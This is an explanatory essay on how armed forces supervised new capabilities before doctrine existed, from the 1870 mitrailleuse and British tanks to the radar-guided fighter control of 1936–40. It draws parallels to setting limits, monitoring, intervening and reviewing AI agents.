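# How institutions learn to supervise a new capability before doctrine for it exists

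## What does it mean to supervise something without doctrine?

Military doctrine is the set of methods an armed force officially adopts and teaches for using and commanding its people and equipment. New technology often reaches units before it has a doctrine. This happened with tanks, radar, nuclear weapons and automated air defences, and officers had to decide without a manual what the new equipment was for, who could order it into action and how to tell whether it was working. Similar questions now come up about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little direction from a person. A French gun of 1870 is a fairly simple example of the difficulty.

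The mitrailleuse was an early hand-cranked machine gun. It looked like a bronze cannon, but its barrel held twenty-five steel tubes that fired one after another as the gunner turned the crank. The crew then replaced the empty cartridge block with a full one, and a good crew could keep up about a hundred rounds a minute. Napoleon III paid for the work out of secret funds, and during trials at Satory, near Versailles, in 1868, the army hid the guns in tents for fear of spies. About 190 were ready for the field when war with Prussia broke out in July 1870, but they did little to prevent France's defeat.

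In the usual account, the mitrailleuse was so secret that virtually no one knew how to operate it, and the French army then used it "for some reason as artillery", as the popular history site HistoryNet puts it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942) treats Napoleon III's decision to re-equip a third of his field batteries with the gun as a fatal blunder.

But Jean-Baptiste Verchère de Reffye, the officer who designed the French gun, meant it for artillery work, and its official name was *canon à balles*, the cannon that fires bullets. It was meant to hit troops between roughly 1,000 and 2,500 metres away, beyond the reach of rifles and of grapeshot (clusters of small balls fired from a cannon). Commanders who lined the guns up in batteries of six, well back from the Prussian rifles, were using them as the designer intended. Nobody had found out how this would work against an enemy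 with good field guns. In *Technology and Military Doctrine* (2004), the American historian and Air Force reserve general I. B. Holley recounts that when the two sides' guns fired at each other, the Prussians prevailed because their guns had greater range.

According to an unsigned account at Weapons and Warfare, the French army did train crews, but so secretly that on mobilisation it unwittingly posted them to other duties, and improvised crews took over the guns. This claim needs a stronger source. If it is true, the army had trained the crews it needed but lost track of them.

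Holley concludes that the gun failed because of doctrine, not technology, and that only a few observers saw this at the time. He is mostly right, but the gun had faults that no manual could have cured. Its bullets flew in such a tight bunch that several often hit the same Prussian soldier; at Forbach, in August 1870, four hit a single general from 600 metres. It could sweep only a narrow front. And fewer than 200 guns went to war alongside some 100,000 of the army's new rifles, so even perfect handling would hardly have changed the campaign. But the gun did work when it was used well. At the battle of Gravelotte, a battery under a Captain Barbe found its range quickly and devastated massed Prussian infantry.

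### What the French lacked

In 1870 France had the technology, but a capability also includes the people and procedures that make it usable. Sound doctrine would have given every commander the same answers before the war about which targets suited the gun, at what range to fire, which troops to place it beside, and what a battery should do once Prussian shells began to land on it. An infantry colonel a kilometre away needed those answers as much as the gunners did, because he had to predict what the battery would do. Holley says one of the main purposes of doctrine is to let subordinates who have lost touch with their superiors still act in a way that fits the larger operation.

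Training teaches a particular crew to carry out a method under fire. The mitrailleuse needed six men: one to turn the crank, one to swing the gun from side to side, and four to aim, load and unload. Its breech also became hard to close as burnt powder built up. A crew could master all this and still be in the wrong place on the battlefield. The Satory trials had a similar limit. They showed that the mechanism worked very well, but firing from a tent at distant targets could show little else.

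Local practice means the methods that users work out for themselves before anyone officially adopts them, as ships' crews did with radar in the Second World War. Barbe's gunners presumably had some. Mitrailleuse crews generally objected to being placed close to the regular artillery, which they may have learned from experience. Little of this seems to have reached senior officers. Reffye complained in 1875 that very few officers understood the weapon, and that it had far more supporters among the young men who had served it in the war than among their seniors.

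The command arrangement is the set of rules on who may order, permit, stop and answer for the use of a capability. The mitrailleuse belonged to the French artillery, so artillerymen decided where it was used. The US Army had made the same choice with its own rapid-fire weapon, the Gatling gun. Holley writes that its Ordnance Department bought 150 of them in 1867 and assigned them to the field artillery, because a gun that needed a massive carriage and a team of horses looked like an artillery piece. If either army had given the guns to the infantry, infantry officers would have controlled them and expected different things of them.

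Command arrangements can also grow out of local practice. British troops in the First World War found that they had to group their machine guns in combat. In October 1915 the army made the grouping official by placing all its Vickers guns under a new Machine Gun Corps, according to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Once the army's experts were in one organisation, new techniques followed, including firing over the heads of friendly troops at areas the gunners had plotted on a map beforehand.

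### From a concept to a doctrine

In early 1943 Holley was a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery. Operational researchers, who used science and statistics to measure how weapons performed in real use, showed that he and his fellow instructors were teaching it wrongly. That experience led him to the subject, and he went on to write about how armed forces could arrive at better teaching.

Holley distinguishes between a concept and a doctrine. A concept is a hypothesis, inferred from observation, that a method may work. A doctrine is an officially approved generalisation, drawn from many recorded cases, that the method usually works. Holley illustrates the difference with the fighter pilots of the First World War, who had mounted machine guns on their aircraft and then found that they could hardly hit a fast target from a moving plane. One of them might have reasoned that if he attacked from directly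 behind, the enemy would be less likely to see him coming and would not drift across his sights. That idea would have been a concept. More pilots tried attacking from behind, from above and out of the sun, and they shot down more aircraft. Instructors began teaching the method to beginners, which made it what Holley calls informal doctrine, a local practice that was not yet official. It became full doctrine when it entered the official manuals.

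Holley divides the work of producing doctrine into three phases. The first is collection, from combat, exercises, war games and foreign armies. He insists that experience is useful to an institution only when someone has written it down, and that a well-recorded exercise can be worth more than a badly recorded battle. The second is formulation. Analysts compare similar cases to find what the successes had in common, then look for cases that do not fit and ask why. They draft a statement and expose it to criticism, ideally in a journal where nobody's rank is at stake. The third is dissemination. Holley wanted manuals to include the evidence behind their rules so that readers could check the reasoning.

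On Holley's account, a brand-new capability can have concepts but not doctrine, because there is no experience to generalise from. He allows an exception for capabilities such as nuclear weapons, where experience is nearly impossible to gather and doctrine has to extrapolate. Reffye's idea about ranges was also a concept, but it had official backing, and the army placed its guns as though the question were settled. Treating a concept as settled is in one respect worse than having no rule, because those in charge then have little reason to look for a better one.

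Holley is not entirely consistent about how binding doctrine should be. In one essay he calls it the one best way to do a job. Elsewhere he calls it only what has usually worked best, a starting point for an officer who must still judge each situation. The looser version seems safer for anything new, when few cases have been recorded and the next may not resemble them.

A lack of doctrine can also hold back the development of equipment. Holley (1953), in *Ideas and Weapons*, drew this conclusion from three studies he wrote near the end of the Second World War, on light liaison aircraft, aircraft gun turrets and rotary-wing aircraft. In all three, the pace of development between the wars had depended chiefly on how well anyone had defined the equipment's purpose. A change of doctrine can also transform the value of old equipment. A British division had 24 machine guns in both 1899 and 1914,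 and more than 500 by the end of 1918. Holley attributes the increase to a revolution in thinking, since the gun had changed only in detail. Wartime factories and budgets must have contributed too, though he points out that the pre-war army had found money for other weapons.

### The four jobs of supervision

Supervision is narrower than doctrine. It means setting limits beforehand on what a person or machine may do, watching what happens, stepping in when necessary and reviewing the result. For AI systems, it is usually called oversight. People have to do these four jobs even when no one has written a manual, and they then rely on rules from elsewhere, their own judgement and improvised checks.

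Institutions usually borrow limits for a new capability from the most similar one they already have. The French and American armies both took theirs from field artillery. Borrowing is quick and everyone already understands the rules, but rules for placing a field gun depend on its range, which the mitrailleuse did not have. Where nothing similar exists, people guess. In December 1913 a young American lieutenant, Henry Arnold, published a list of the probable uses of aircraft in order of importance. Holley relates that he put reconnaissance first and offensive operations last, which was reasonable given how little aircraft could then lift. Arnold later commanded the US Army Air Forces, which made bombing the centre of their doctrine.

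Watching depends on knowing what good and bad performance look like, and with a new capability that knowledge is often one person's opinion. Mitrailleuse batteries had a more basic problem, because gunners could see where a shell burst but not where bullets struck the ground 1,500 metres away. Unless the enemy's ranks visibly broke, a battery could keep missing without anyone realising it.

To step in, somebody needs the authority to halt or redirect the action, a means of doing so and enough time. Without rules, that authority tends to be personal. Holley describes how John Henry Parker, an American infantry captain, persuaded the general commanding the 1898 expedition to Cuba to let him form a separate machine-gun battery. Parker took the guns to the front at Santiago and gave the infantry effective support, a better use than the artillery had found for them. The arrangement depended on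 one general's consent. Stepping in is most serious when an action cannot be undone, as with firing a weapon. The right to permit such an action is called release authority.

Improvised review often amounts to asking people to write down what went wrong. In 1862 the US Army's Chief of Ordnance asked his officers in the field to keep daily notes of defects in weapons. Holley objects that the scheme relied on the initiative of individual officers and revealed problems only after they had happened. Five years later the army required its artillery batteries to report every shot on a printed form. People can also distort the record. Holley repeats a story about a fleet exercise in which ships fired at a radio-controlled drone flying at 80 miles an hour while King George V watched. The ships shot so badly that the drone's controller deliberately crashed it into the sea so the king would not see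 it fly through the fleet unharmed.

Even an honest review can go wrong when nobody has settled how a machine should be used, because the reviewer cannot easily tell a bad machine from a good one used in the wrong place. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most observers blamed the mitrailleuse itself. William Hazen, an American general who watched the war, reported that the Germans held the gun in contempt and doubted that it would become a permanent weapon.

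### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal, without a person directing each step. For example, someone might ask one to arrange a trip to a wedding. The agent looks up trains, compares hotels, pays for both with the traveller's card and emails the hosts an arrival time.

In that example, the traveller can do all four jobs by setting a spending cap, following the list of steps as the agent works, refusing a booking when the agent asks for approval (a permission prompt), and checking the card statement at the end of the month. People compare this with the military cases because the jobs have to be done before there is much recorded experience to draw on, and because some actions, such as making a payment or sending a message, are hard to reverse. The comparison with the mitrailleuse is limited because that gun fired when a man turned the crank, whereas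 an agent chooses its own next step. Automated air defence is a closer comparison because a machine can also select and carry out an action there while the person responsible is still working out what the machine has detected.

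## Why does doctrine come late, and why do some armed forces learn sooner than others?

Some delay in writing doctrine is unavoidable because a new capability, like the mitrailleuse in 1870, has no record of use in battle to generalise from. Ventham (2016) points out in *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training* that when British crews first took tanks into battle in September 1916, nobody had combat experience with them to base a doctrine on. There were also too few vehicles and weapons to train the crews properly.

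Armed forces also resist change because they need thousands of strangers to act predictably under fire, and so reward doing established tasks in the established way. The political scientist Stephen Rosen, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*, writes that military organisations have difficulty changing because "they are designed not to change." The shortage of evidence affects every armed force in much the same way, but resistance to change varies a good deal, and most of the research tries to explain why.

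### How long does it take?

The table dates four stages for five capabilities. Users seldom record the first time they try something, so the local practice column gives an early documented example rather than the first one. For drones and cyber operations, secret guidance may well be older than the public documents.

| Capability | First use | First local practice | First written guidance | Binding doctrine |
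|---|---|---|---|---|
| British tanks | 15 September 1916, on the Somme | 26 September 1916, a tank and infantry clear a trench together | February 1916, Swinton's notes | 1918, tank section in the manual for divisions |
| US shipboard radar | Early 1939, sea trials in USS *New York* | February 1942, USS *Lexington* directs fighters by radar | November 1942, Pacific Fleet order to set up a combat centre in each ship | June 1943, Pacific Fleet tactical orders |
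| Control of US nuclear weapons | 6 August 1945, Hiroshima | 10 August 1945, Truman bars further use without his approval | 25 July 1945, order to the bomber force | August 1946 for custody, by law; September 1948 for the decision to use |
| US armed drones (since 2001) | 7 October 2001, Afghanistan | March 2002, a Predator supports troops at Takur Ghar | 2006, army and multi-service manuals | May 2013, presidential rules for strikes outside war zones |
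| US military cyber operations | 1999, Kosovo air war (limited, and details disputed) | By 2010, in support of marines in Afghanistan | October 1998, joint manual on information operations | February 2013, joint manual on cyberspace operations |

With tanks, written guidance came before the fighting. Ernest Swinton, the British officer who had suggested an armoured vehicle in 1914, wrote it. In his history *Tanks in the Great War 1914-1918*, the Tank Corps staff officer J. F. C. Fuller calls Swinton's paper the first tactical note published on tanks. Swinton took command of the new tank unit in March 1916, according to the Western Front Association's *Organisation and Administration of The Tank Corps* (2008). By June there was a second set of guidance, *Notes on Tactics for Tanks* (1916). It explained that a tank could travel at up to four miles an hour, cross a ten-foot trench and push through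 barbed wire, but could not get through a closely planted orchard, all of which could be learned from trials in England.

Swinton had urged the army to save its tanks until it could use a large number at once, but his advice did not bind the generals. Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, wanted help on the Somme and sent in the 49 he had, about a third of which never reached the starting line. Few officers can have read Swinton's advice by then. The surviving copies that the King's College London archives list as his *Printed notes on the use of tanks, Feb 1916* are marked secret and have a printing date of January 1917, after the attack.

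Local practice followed within days. On 26 September, near Gueudecourt, one tank drove along a German trench while infantry with grenades followed it and an aircraft fired from above. About 370 Germans surrendered, and the British suffered five casualties. Official pamphlets then appeared at intervals. A list posted on the Great War Forum by IPT (2017) includes notes on using tanks to support infantry (May 1917), instructions for training the Tank Corps (December 1917) and a guide to infantry and tank co-operation (March 1918). The publisher's summary of a study by the historian Hammond describes commanders continuously analysing operations and revising their methods, with much trial and error.

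The first written guidance for tanks came seven months before their first use, but the manual for divisions came only in 1918, well over a year after it. Even then, soldiers had not necessarily practised what the manual taught. The Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers* finds joint training of tanks and infantry strikingly inadequate as late as June 1918. Tank commanders approved of the guidance they had by the end of the war, according to a report quoted by Weapons and Warfare. Ventham blames the patchy results of the last months mainly on a shortage of tanks in the right places, not on poor doctrine.

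The delays in the other rows also depend on how the capability and its doctrine are defined. The US joint staff issued a manual for unmanned aircraft in 1993, but it dealt with reconnaissance, so whether armed drones had written guidance before their first strike depends on whether a drone with a missile counts as a new capability. For cyber operations, a manual that discussed attacks on computer networks came out some months before the first reported use, and a manual devoted to the subject came out nearly fourteen years after it. Critics who think armed forces are slow tend to count from invention to binding doctrine, while defenders can point to the early notes. For supervision, the most useful measure is probably the time between first use and the first rule that binds people who had no part in writing it.

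Famous cases are also a biased sample. Researchers usually count a change as a military innovation only if it made a force more effective, though Kendrick Kuo has studied innovations that did harm. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a study for the research institute RAND, observed that most existing work concerned great powers and big wars. It looked instead at Israel, North Vietnam and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, but all three cases were successes too. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) notes that American examples dominate the field and that many of its scholars work closely with the armed forces they study.

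The table has the same bias, since all five capabilities lasted and four of the rows are American. In autumn 1944 a US Navy unit in the Solomon Islands flew several dozen explosive drones at Japanese targets, steering them by television. The navy then disbanded the unit, so the capability has a date of first use but never got a doctrine. Leaving out such cases makes the delays look shorter than they were, although leaving out the many small changes that armies absorb easily makes them look longer.

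### Six explanations

In 2006 the analyst Adam Grissom sorted research on military innovation into four schools, which Griffin (2017) lists in *Military Innovation Studies* as civil-military relations, rivalry between services, competition within a service, and culture. Grissom complained that all four focused mainly on change imposed from the top, and many scholars have since studied change that starts with users. Another line of work concerns money and organisational capacity.

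**Civilian intervention.** Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. In his account, armed forces protect their budgets and routines, and they prefer offensive plans because an attacker has more control over events. Ministers mostly leave them alone in quiet years. When a foreign threat grows, ministers scrutinise them and force change, helped by unconventional officers who supply the expertise that politicians lack. British air defence is his best example. The US Army in the early 1960s is a counterexample. President Kennedy pressed it hard to turn towards counter-insurgency, and it added courses and units but kept preparing mainly for conventional war.

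**New career paths.** In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen found that civilian leaders had much less influence. He argues that peacetime change depends on respected senior officers who have a new idea of how to fight and create a way for younger officers to practise it and still be promoted. This is slow because the younger officers need years to reach command. Isaacson and colleagues also note that Posen thinks a recent failure can push an armed force to change, while Rosen thinks failure is neither necessary nor sufficient.

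Rosen's best case is American carrier aviation. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's aviation bureau from 1921, worked to let pilots win promotion without leaving flying, and by the Second World War the navy had admirals who understood aircraft. Civilians played a part even here, since Congress reserved the command of carriers for aviators in 1926. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, sees the same mechanism in the US Air Force's new career fields for drone operations and the army's incentives for cyber specialists. But the air force set up a separate career for drone pilots only around 2010, about nine years after the first drone strike, so the career path helped sustain a capability that others had already started.

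Rivalry between services can speed up learning, because a service that fears losing money or missions to another has a reason to adopt something new. The US Navy's Polaris missile submarines gave it a share of the nuclear mission that the air force had dominated, and the first went on patrol in November 1960, about four years after the programme began. Under the same pressure, the army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield in the late 1950s, then abandoned the design within a few years. Rivalry can evidently hurry a service into poor doctrine as well as good. It can also delay adoption when two services claim the same capability.

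Elizabeth Kier argues that an army's culture can shape its doctrine. Her main example is the French army between the wars. In 1928 politicians who distrusted a professional army cut conscript service to one year. French officers were convinced that one-year soldiers could fight only tightly controlled, defensive battles, so they adopted a doctrine to match. Kier attributes this belief to the army's culture because officers elsewhere thought short-service troops could attack. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, as Griffin summarises their work, identify three ways a force's culture can change: senior leaders reshape it, an outside shock breaks it, or the force imitates foreign professionals.

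A later study by Dima Adamsky is perhaps the best evidence that culture matters. The United States developed precision weapons and the electronics behind them, but Soviet officers, who could not match the technology, were the first to recognise that it would transform war. Israel was the first to use it, for narrow battlefield purposes. You would not have predicted that order from money and technical skill. But Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their framework because they thought it had little predictive power. Griffin also notes that Kier claims culture has causal force of its own, then qualifies the claim. Culture seems better at explaining what kind of doctrine an army adopts than when it adopts one.

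Change can come from below because users have immediate problems and cannot wait for a manual. German anti-aircraft crews in the Spanish Civil War found that their 88 mm gun could destroy tanks. A German army review dismissed the idea in 1937, but crews used the gun against tanks again in France in 1940, and it became one of the best-known anti-tank weapons of the Second World War. The Hoover Institution's *Tactical Innovation in the Military* traces Ukraine's use of small drones to individual units and civilian hobbyists who bought or built whatever they could.

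The main objection is that changes made from below may not last. Nina Kollars studied soldiers in Vietnam and Iraq who fitted trucks with armour and guns to protect convoys. She found that their improvised networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce permanent change. Sergio Catignani, writing on the British army in Afghanistan, adds that good local fixes can relieve headquarters of the pressure to learn. An article in Small Wars Journal calls it a misconception that innovation from below creates lasting change at all.

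In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains the spread of new military methods by how much money they cost and how much an organisation must change to use them. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and change, and few navies have operated them well. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to adopt, and Horowitz finds that older armed groups with settled methods mostly did not take it up. The Iraqi army of 1990 also fits this explanation, because it had a formidable stock of equipment but was weak in tactics, maintenance and night training.

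The theory explains timing less well. It also fits poorly with evidence that shortage can encourage invention. Isaacson and colleagues credit the North Vietnamese army with making American air power and armour less effective through infantry tactics that were neither new nor expensive.

These explanations overlap more than the disputes over them suggest. A minister can make a change possible, an ambitious admiral can carry it out, and a crew may already have worked out the method. Griffin complains that the schools of thought rarely compete, because scholars prefer to present their work as a supplement to everyone else's. The argument over British air defence is an exception.

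### Who made British air defence?

In 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a working system that combined radar, ground observers, control rooms and fighters. Posen credits the government, arguing that ministers forced a defensive strategy on a service that wanted bombers. In his account, they backed radar from 1934, before which "almost nothing of any use had been done", and put fighters first from 1937, with help from Hugh Dowding, the outsider who led Fighter Command. Rosen replies that air defence evolved with the support of the RAF's own leaders from 1923. The historian John Ferris agrees with Rosen and goes further, calling the Battle of Britain a walk-over.

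Group Captain John Alexander, in *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, checked both versions against the archives. The minutes of meetings held in July 1923 to divide up a new home force of 52 squadrons support Rosen's version. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF and a firm believer in bombing, wanted only 13 fighter squadrons. His four senior commanders in Britain asked for between 14 and 20, and he settled on 17. The officers also looked for scientific help early. In October 1934, the chemist Henry Tizard visited Air Marshal Robert Brooke-Popham's headquarters to discuss "electrical" ways of detecting aircraft, three months before Tizard's committee first met. At the end of January 1935, before anyone had demonstrated radar to the air force, Brooke-Popham's committee recommended using science to improve warning.

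There is good evidence for Posen's view too. The cabinet, not the RAF, decided to create the home force, while assuming there would be no major war for ten years. In 1934 the new head of the air force, Edward Ellington, refused to add fighter squadrons at the expense of bombers until the 1923 plan was complete. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, persuaded the cabinet to overrule the Air Ministry. The expansion plan that followed had 28 fighter squadrons and 41 bomber squadrons, up from 17 and 35 in the 1923 plan. In late 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for co-ordinating defence, gave fighters priority over heavy bombers, largely because Britain could not afford to match Germany's bomber force.

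Much of the disagreement comes from where each account begins. In The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System*, Austin Duncan, a US Marine officer, dates the serious work from the creation of Fighter Command in 1936 and gives much of the credit to Inskip and Tizard. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategic Misfortunes* traces a fairly consistent effort back to 1915–16, which makes the 1930s look like a continuation. The early episodes do not settle this disagreement. After German bombers killed 162 people in London in June 1917, a committee of two politicians took eight days to recommend a single commander for all of the city's air defences, and an officer, Edward Ashmore, then worked out how the defences should operate.

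Alexander concludes that political priority and the air force's own expertise worked together. The minutes and dates support him, which matters because he is an RAF officer and might favour his own service. Ministers decided how much air defence Britain would have and when to expand it. Officers had preserved the knowledge of how to run it, which ministers could not have supplied in 1937 if the air force had let it lapse.

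### Who writes the first rules?

The explanations differ on who is likely to set the first limits on a new capability. In Posen's, it would be ministers and their officials. In Rosen's, it would be a senior officer who wants the capability to succeed, and later the school of whatever branch he founds. If rivalry matters most, each service would write its own rules, and there would be no common set until someone above them insisted on one. If culture matters most, the first rules would be an old branch's rules with a few changes, which is roughly what happened with the mitrailleuse. If change comes from below, crews would write notes for one another and headquarters would copy them later. Horowitz's theory is mainly about how methods spread, and it suggests that late adopters will borrow a pioneer's manual if their organisations can cope with it.

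None of these theories fits all five capabilities in the table. Nuclear weapons fit Posen's theory, since the president stepped in four days after Hiroshima. With radar, the fleet commander ordered every ship to set up a combat centre but left the crews to work out how to run it. The early rules for cyber operations came from joint staff officers and, in 1999, from Pentagon lawyers, whose role none of the theories covers in much detail. According to War on the Rocks, new US Army doctrine tends to start in small groups outside the normal bureaucracy and then needs a network of supporters to get it adopted.

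The case of the tank fits Rosen's account best, and it shows a weakness in letting a promoter write the rules. Swinton had proposed the tank and was about to command the unit, just as Reffye had designed the mitrailleuse and decided what it was for. Promoters know the technology better than anyone, but they are badly placed to judge when it should not be used.

Political leaders can be slow to write rules even when one action could have consequences for the whole country. Armed drone strikes outside war zones were politically serious from the start, but the first detailed presidential rules for approving them date from 2013.

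### Is AI different?

Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that the lag between a technology being ready and armed forces using it widely has changed. During the Cold War, she writes, it often lasted years, because testing took a long time, services quarrelled and doctrine adapted slowly. Her examples include the laser-guided bomb, which American aircraft first used in combat in 1968. According to a review by the historian Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, only about 10 per cent of American bombs and missiles in the Gulf War of 1991 were precision-guided, though they did some 85 per cent of the damage.

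AI, by contrast, can go from the laboratory to the battlefield in months. Kreps describes four routes. Senior leaders can sponsor a programme, as they did with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which trained software to spot objects in video and was using it in live operations less than a year later. Armed forces can try tools out in exercises. Units can adopt commercial tools without permission, which she calls shadow use. Finally, developers can change a system while troops are fighting with it. Updates to Ukraine's Delta, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, arrived in days during the fighting.

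Kreps thinks this speed leaves doctrine, training and oversight behind. India fielded an AI-assisted air defence network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so two allies could look at the same data and act differently. Kreps wants common rules on the confidence level a system's output must reach before operators act on it. She also wants exercises that give several units the same information to see where their responses differ.

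Kreps writes that the gap between what is technically possible and what doctrine has absorbed has shrunk to months, but most of her examples show only that AI reaches users sooner. Ukrainian soldiers began using WhatsApp and Telegram early in the war because they were convenient. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024, more than two and a half years after the full-scale invasion. The British army took less time to produce its 1918 manual for tanks. If doctrine takes as long to write as ever, faster fielding means that soldiers use new technology for longer without it.

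Armed forces have fielded new weapons quickly in wartime before. The first experimental tank was finished in December 1915 and tanks were in battle nine months later, about as fast as Maven. There is less precedent for a capability that changes every few days after it reaches its users. A tank crew could learn the faults of a Mark I and expect them to be there the following week, but an operator whose software has just been updated may be relying on experience of an older version. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a record of the model version, the time, the threshold applied and the supporting evidence. Without that record, reviewers could not tell which of their past cases still apply to the system in use.

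## Can an organisation learn to command a capability before it is needed?

In August 1936 the Royal Air Force began to practise guiding fighters by radar, before it had a radar station in service. Officers at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London, assumed that a warning of approaching bombers had arrived and worked out what should happen next. When German bombers came in strength four years later, the RAF had a tested way of intercepting them by day. It was much less prepared for night raids, which the trials had mostly left out.

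The RAF had an earlier system to build on. By 1918 London had a control room in which plotters traced German raiders across a large map, using positions that observers telephoned in every half-minute. DeGering (2018), in *Radar Contact!*, points out that the observers were no use in fog or heavy cloud. Radar could replace their reports over the sea and leave the rest of the system much as it was.

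Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, proposed in February 1935 to detect aircraft by the radio waves they reflected. By the end of July, his team on the Suffolk coast could track aircraft as far as 30 to 40 miles away. Henry Tizard, whose committee advised the Air Ministry on air defence, had flown in the First World War and realised that a pilot would still need someone to direct him to the right place at the right time. According to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*, he got trials of this despite strong resistance from senior military figures. Other officers were keen, including Sholto Douglas, who organised the trials for the Air Ministry.

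### The Biggin Hill trials

In July 1936 Tizard went to the Air Ministry to ask how long fighters would need to intercept a bomber if the defenders learned its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. A bomber flying at 200 mph covers about 33 miles in ten minutes, so he was assuming no more warning than Watson-Watt's equipment had already given.

In *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*, Campbell reconstructs the trials from letters and minutes. She is Douglas's daughter and wants him to have more of the credit, but that hardly affects the results. At first the bombers flew straight from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. Then the bombers were allowed to turn whenever they liked, so controllers had to work out a new course after each turn, and sometimes the fighters missed altogether. As everyone improved,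 the bombers began to change height as well, and finally speed. By April 1937, in twenty runs against a bomber that changed course, height and speed, the controllers brought fighters within three miles of it 85 per cent of the time. That is a looser test than an interception, though on a clear day three miles might be close enough for a pilot to spot the bomber.

The controllers' basic tool was a rule that Tizard proposed at the start. The controller measured the angle between the bomber's course and a straight line from the fighter to the bomber, then sent the fighter off at the same angle on the same side of the line. The line and the two courses formed a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reached the far corner together.

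If the two aircraft are 40 miles apart and the angle is 40 degrees, each must fly 20 ÷ cos 40°, or about 26 miles, to the meeting point. At 200 mph that takes about 8 minutes. A fighter capable of 250 mph would arrive a minute and a half early and could turn to meet the bomber. The rule is much less useful against a bomber flying across the fighter's front. At 80 degrees the meeting point is 115 miles away, more than half an hour's flying.

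Tizard's team began by making rulers to work out the angle. During one run the station commander, Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, noticed that the controller had sent the fighter on the wrong heading. There was no time to calculate another, so Grenfell judged a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. According to DeGering, this persuaded Tizard that an experienced controller could do much of the work almost by instinct. In Campbell's account, the officers preferred practised judgement by eye from early on, even though someone had suggested an automatic calculator that would allow for the wind.

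Neither account reports a side-by-side test of the two methods, but simple arithmetic may explain why judgement was good enough. A bomber at 200 mph flies more than three miles in a minute. If the controller's information was a minute old, even an exact calculation started from a position more than three miles behind the bomber. A controller who misjudged the angle by five degrees would put the fighter just over two miles off course after 26 miles, and he could correct the error when the next position came in.

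The rule also made corrections easy. While both aircraft hold their courses, the line between them shortens but keeps the same direction, so the angles stay equal. In the example above, the gap has roughly halved after four minutes and both angles are still 40 degrees. If the bomber turned, the controller could see on the map that the angles no longer matched and change the fighter's course until they did.

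The controller still needed to know where his own fighters were. Tizard noted in September 1936 that estimating their position from speed and heading became less reliable the longer the chase lasted and the more often the bomber turned. Ground stations therefore took radio bearings on the fighters. Controllers could also use these bearings to guide pilots home in bad weather, which gave the pilots more confidence in ground control.

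The trials were a deliberate way to develop local practice before a war made it necessary. An RAF history that Campbell quotes credits their success partly to their freedom from undue guidance from above. In December 1937 Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, complained that he had come across the programme for the next round by chance, and asked that all instructions for Biggin Hill go through his headquarters. But the people who would have to use the method had devised it and tried it out, and according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), all of Fighter Command eventually adopted it.

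### From the radar station to the pilot

Radar performed poorly in its first air exercise, in September 1936. Flying boats played the invaders and headed for the new station at Bawdsey in Suffolk. One operator, quoted in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, heard their engines just as he saw the first weak echoes. The transmitter was not putting out enough power. A device meant to display the aircraft's position on a map at Fighter Command was so unreliable that the staff soon gave it up and used the telephone.

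By 1940 the coastal radar network, Chain Home, was working well, and a report passed through several people. An operator, often a member of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, watched a line of light on a screen. As the RAF Museum's *RADAR* explains, an aircraft's echo made a blip on the line, and the blip's position gave the distance. The operator turned a dial until the blip disappeared, which gave the direction, then switched to another set of aerials to estimate the height. The station telephoned the results to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, just outside London.

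Filter room staff had to decide which reports were of the same aircraft. They relied on distance, which stations measured to within a mile or two, because an error in direction could put an aircraft as much as 20 miles from its true position. If one station placed the aircraft 50 miles away and its neighbour 60, the staff drew an arc for each and took the point where the arcs crossed. The number of aircraft was harder to establish. When one station reported a single aircraft and another three, the rule was to accept the higher figure. Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, admits that estimates of large formations were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent.

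Dowding thought the filter room's most difficult job was telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Officers from Bomber and Coastal Commands sat there with details of their own flights. Once a track looked reliable, the staff telephoned it to several operations rooms at the same time. In each room, plotters moved counters across a map table. The counters came in three colours, one for each five-minute period, and the plotters removed them after fifteen minutes so that nobody would act on an old position. Chain Home faced out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear.

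Dowding thought he could not run every interception from his own headquarters. Fighter Command identified raids and, where there was doubt, allotted them to one of its regional groups. The group commander decided which of his sectors should respond and with how many fighters. The sector commander picked the squadrons, and a sector controller guided them by radio. A typical order was "Vector 230", meaning fly a course of 230 degrees. Selected fighters transmitted a signal for about a quarter of every minute so that ground stations could locate them. According to a talk by the historian Derek Wood, printed in Probert and Cox's *The Battle Re-Thought* (1991), the formation's leader took charge when he sighted the enemy, and the controller resumed control when the fighting was over.

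The system could work only as fast as people could read out and plot positions. A report on the August 1937 exercise, the first to use an experimental filter room, estimated that each sector would need one position per minute for every raid. Four raids would require one every fifteen seconds, and a teller passing on reports from five stations would have to speak five times as fast as the observers who supplied them.

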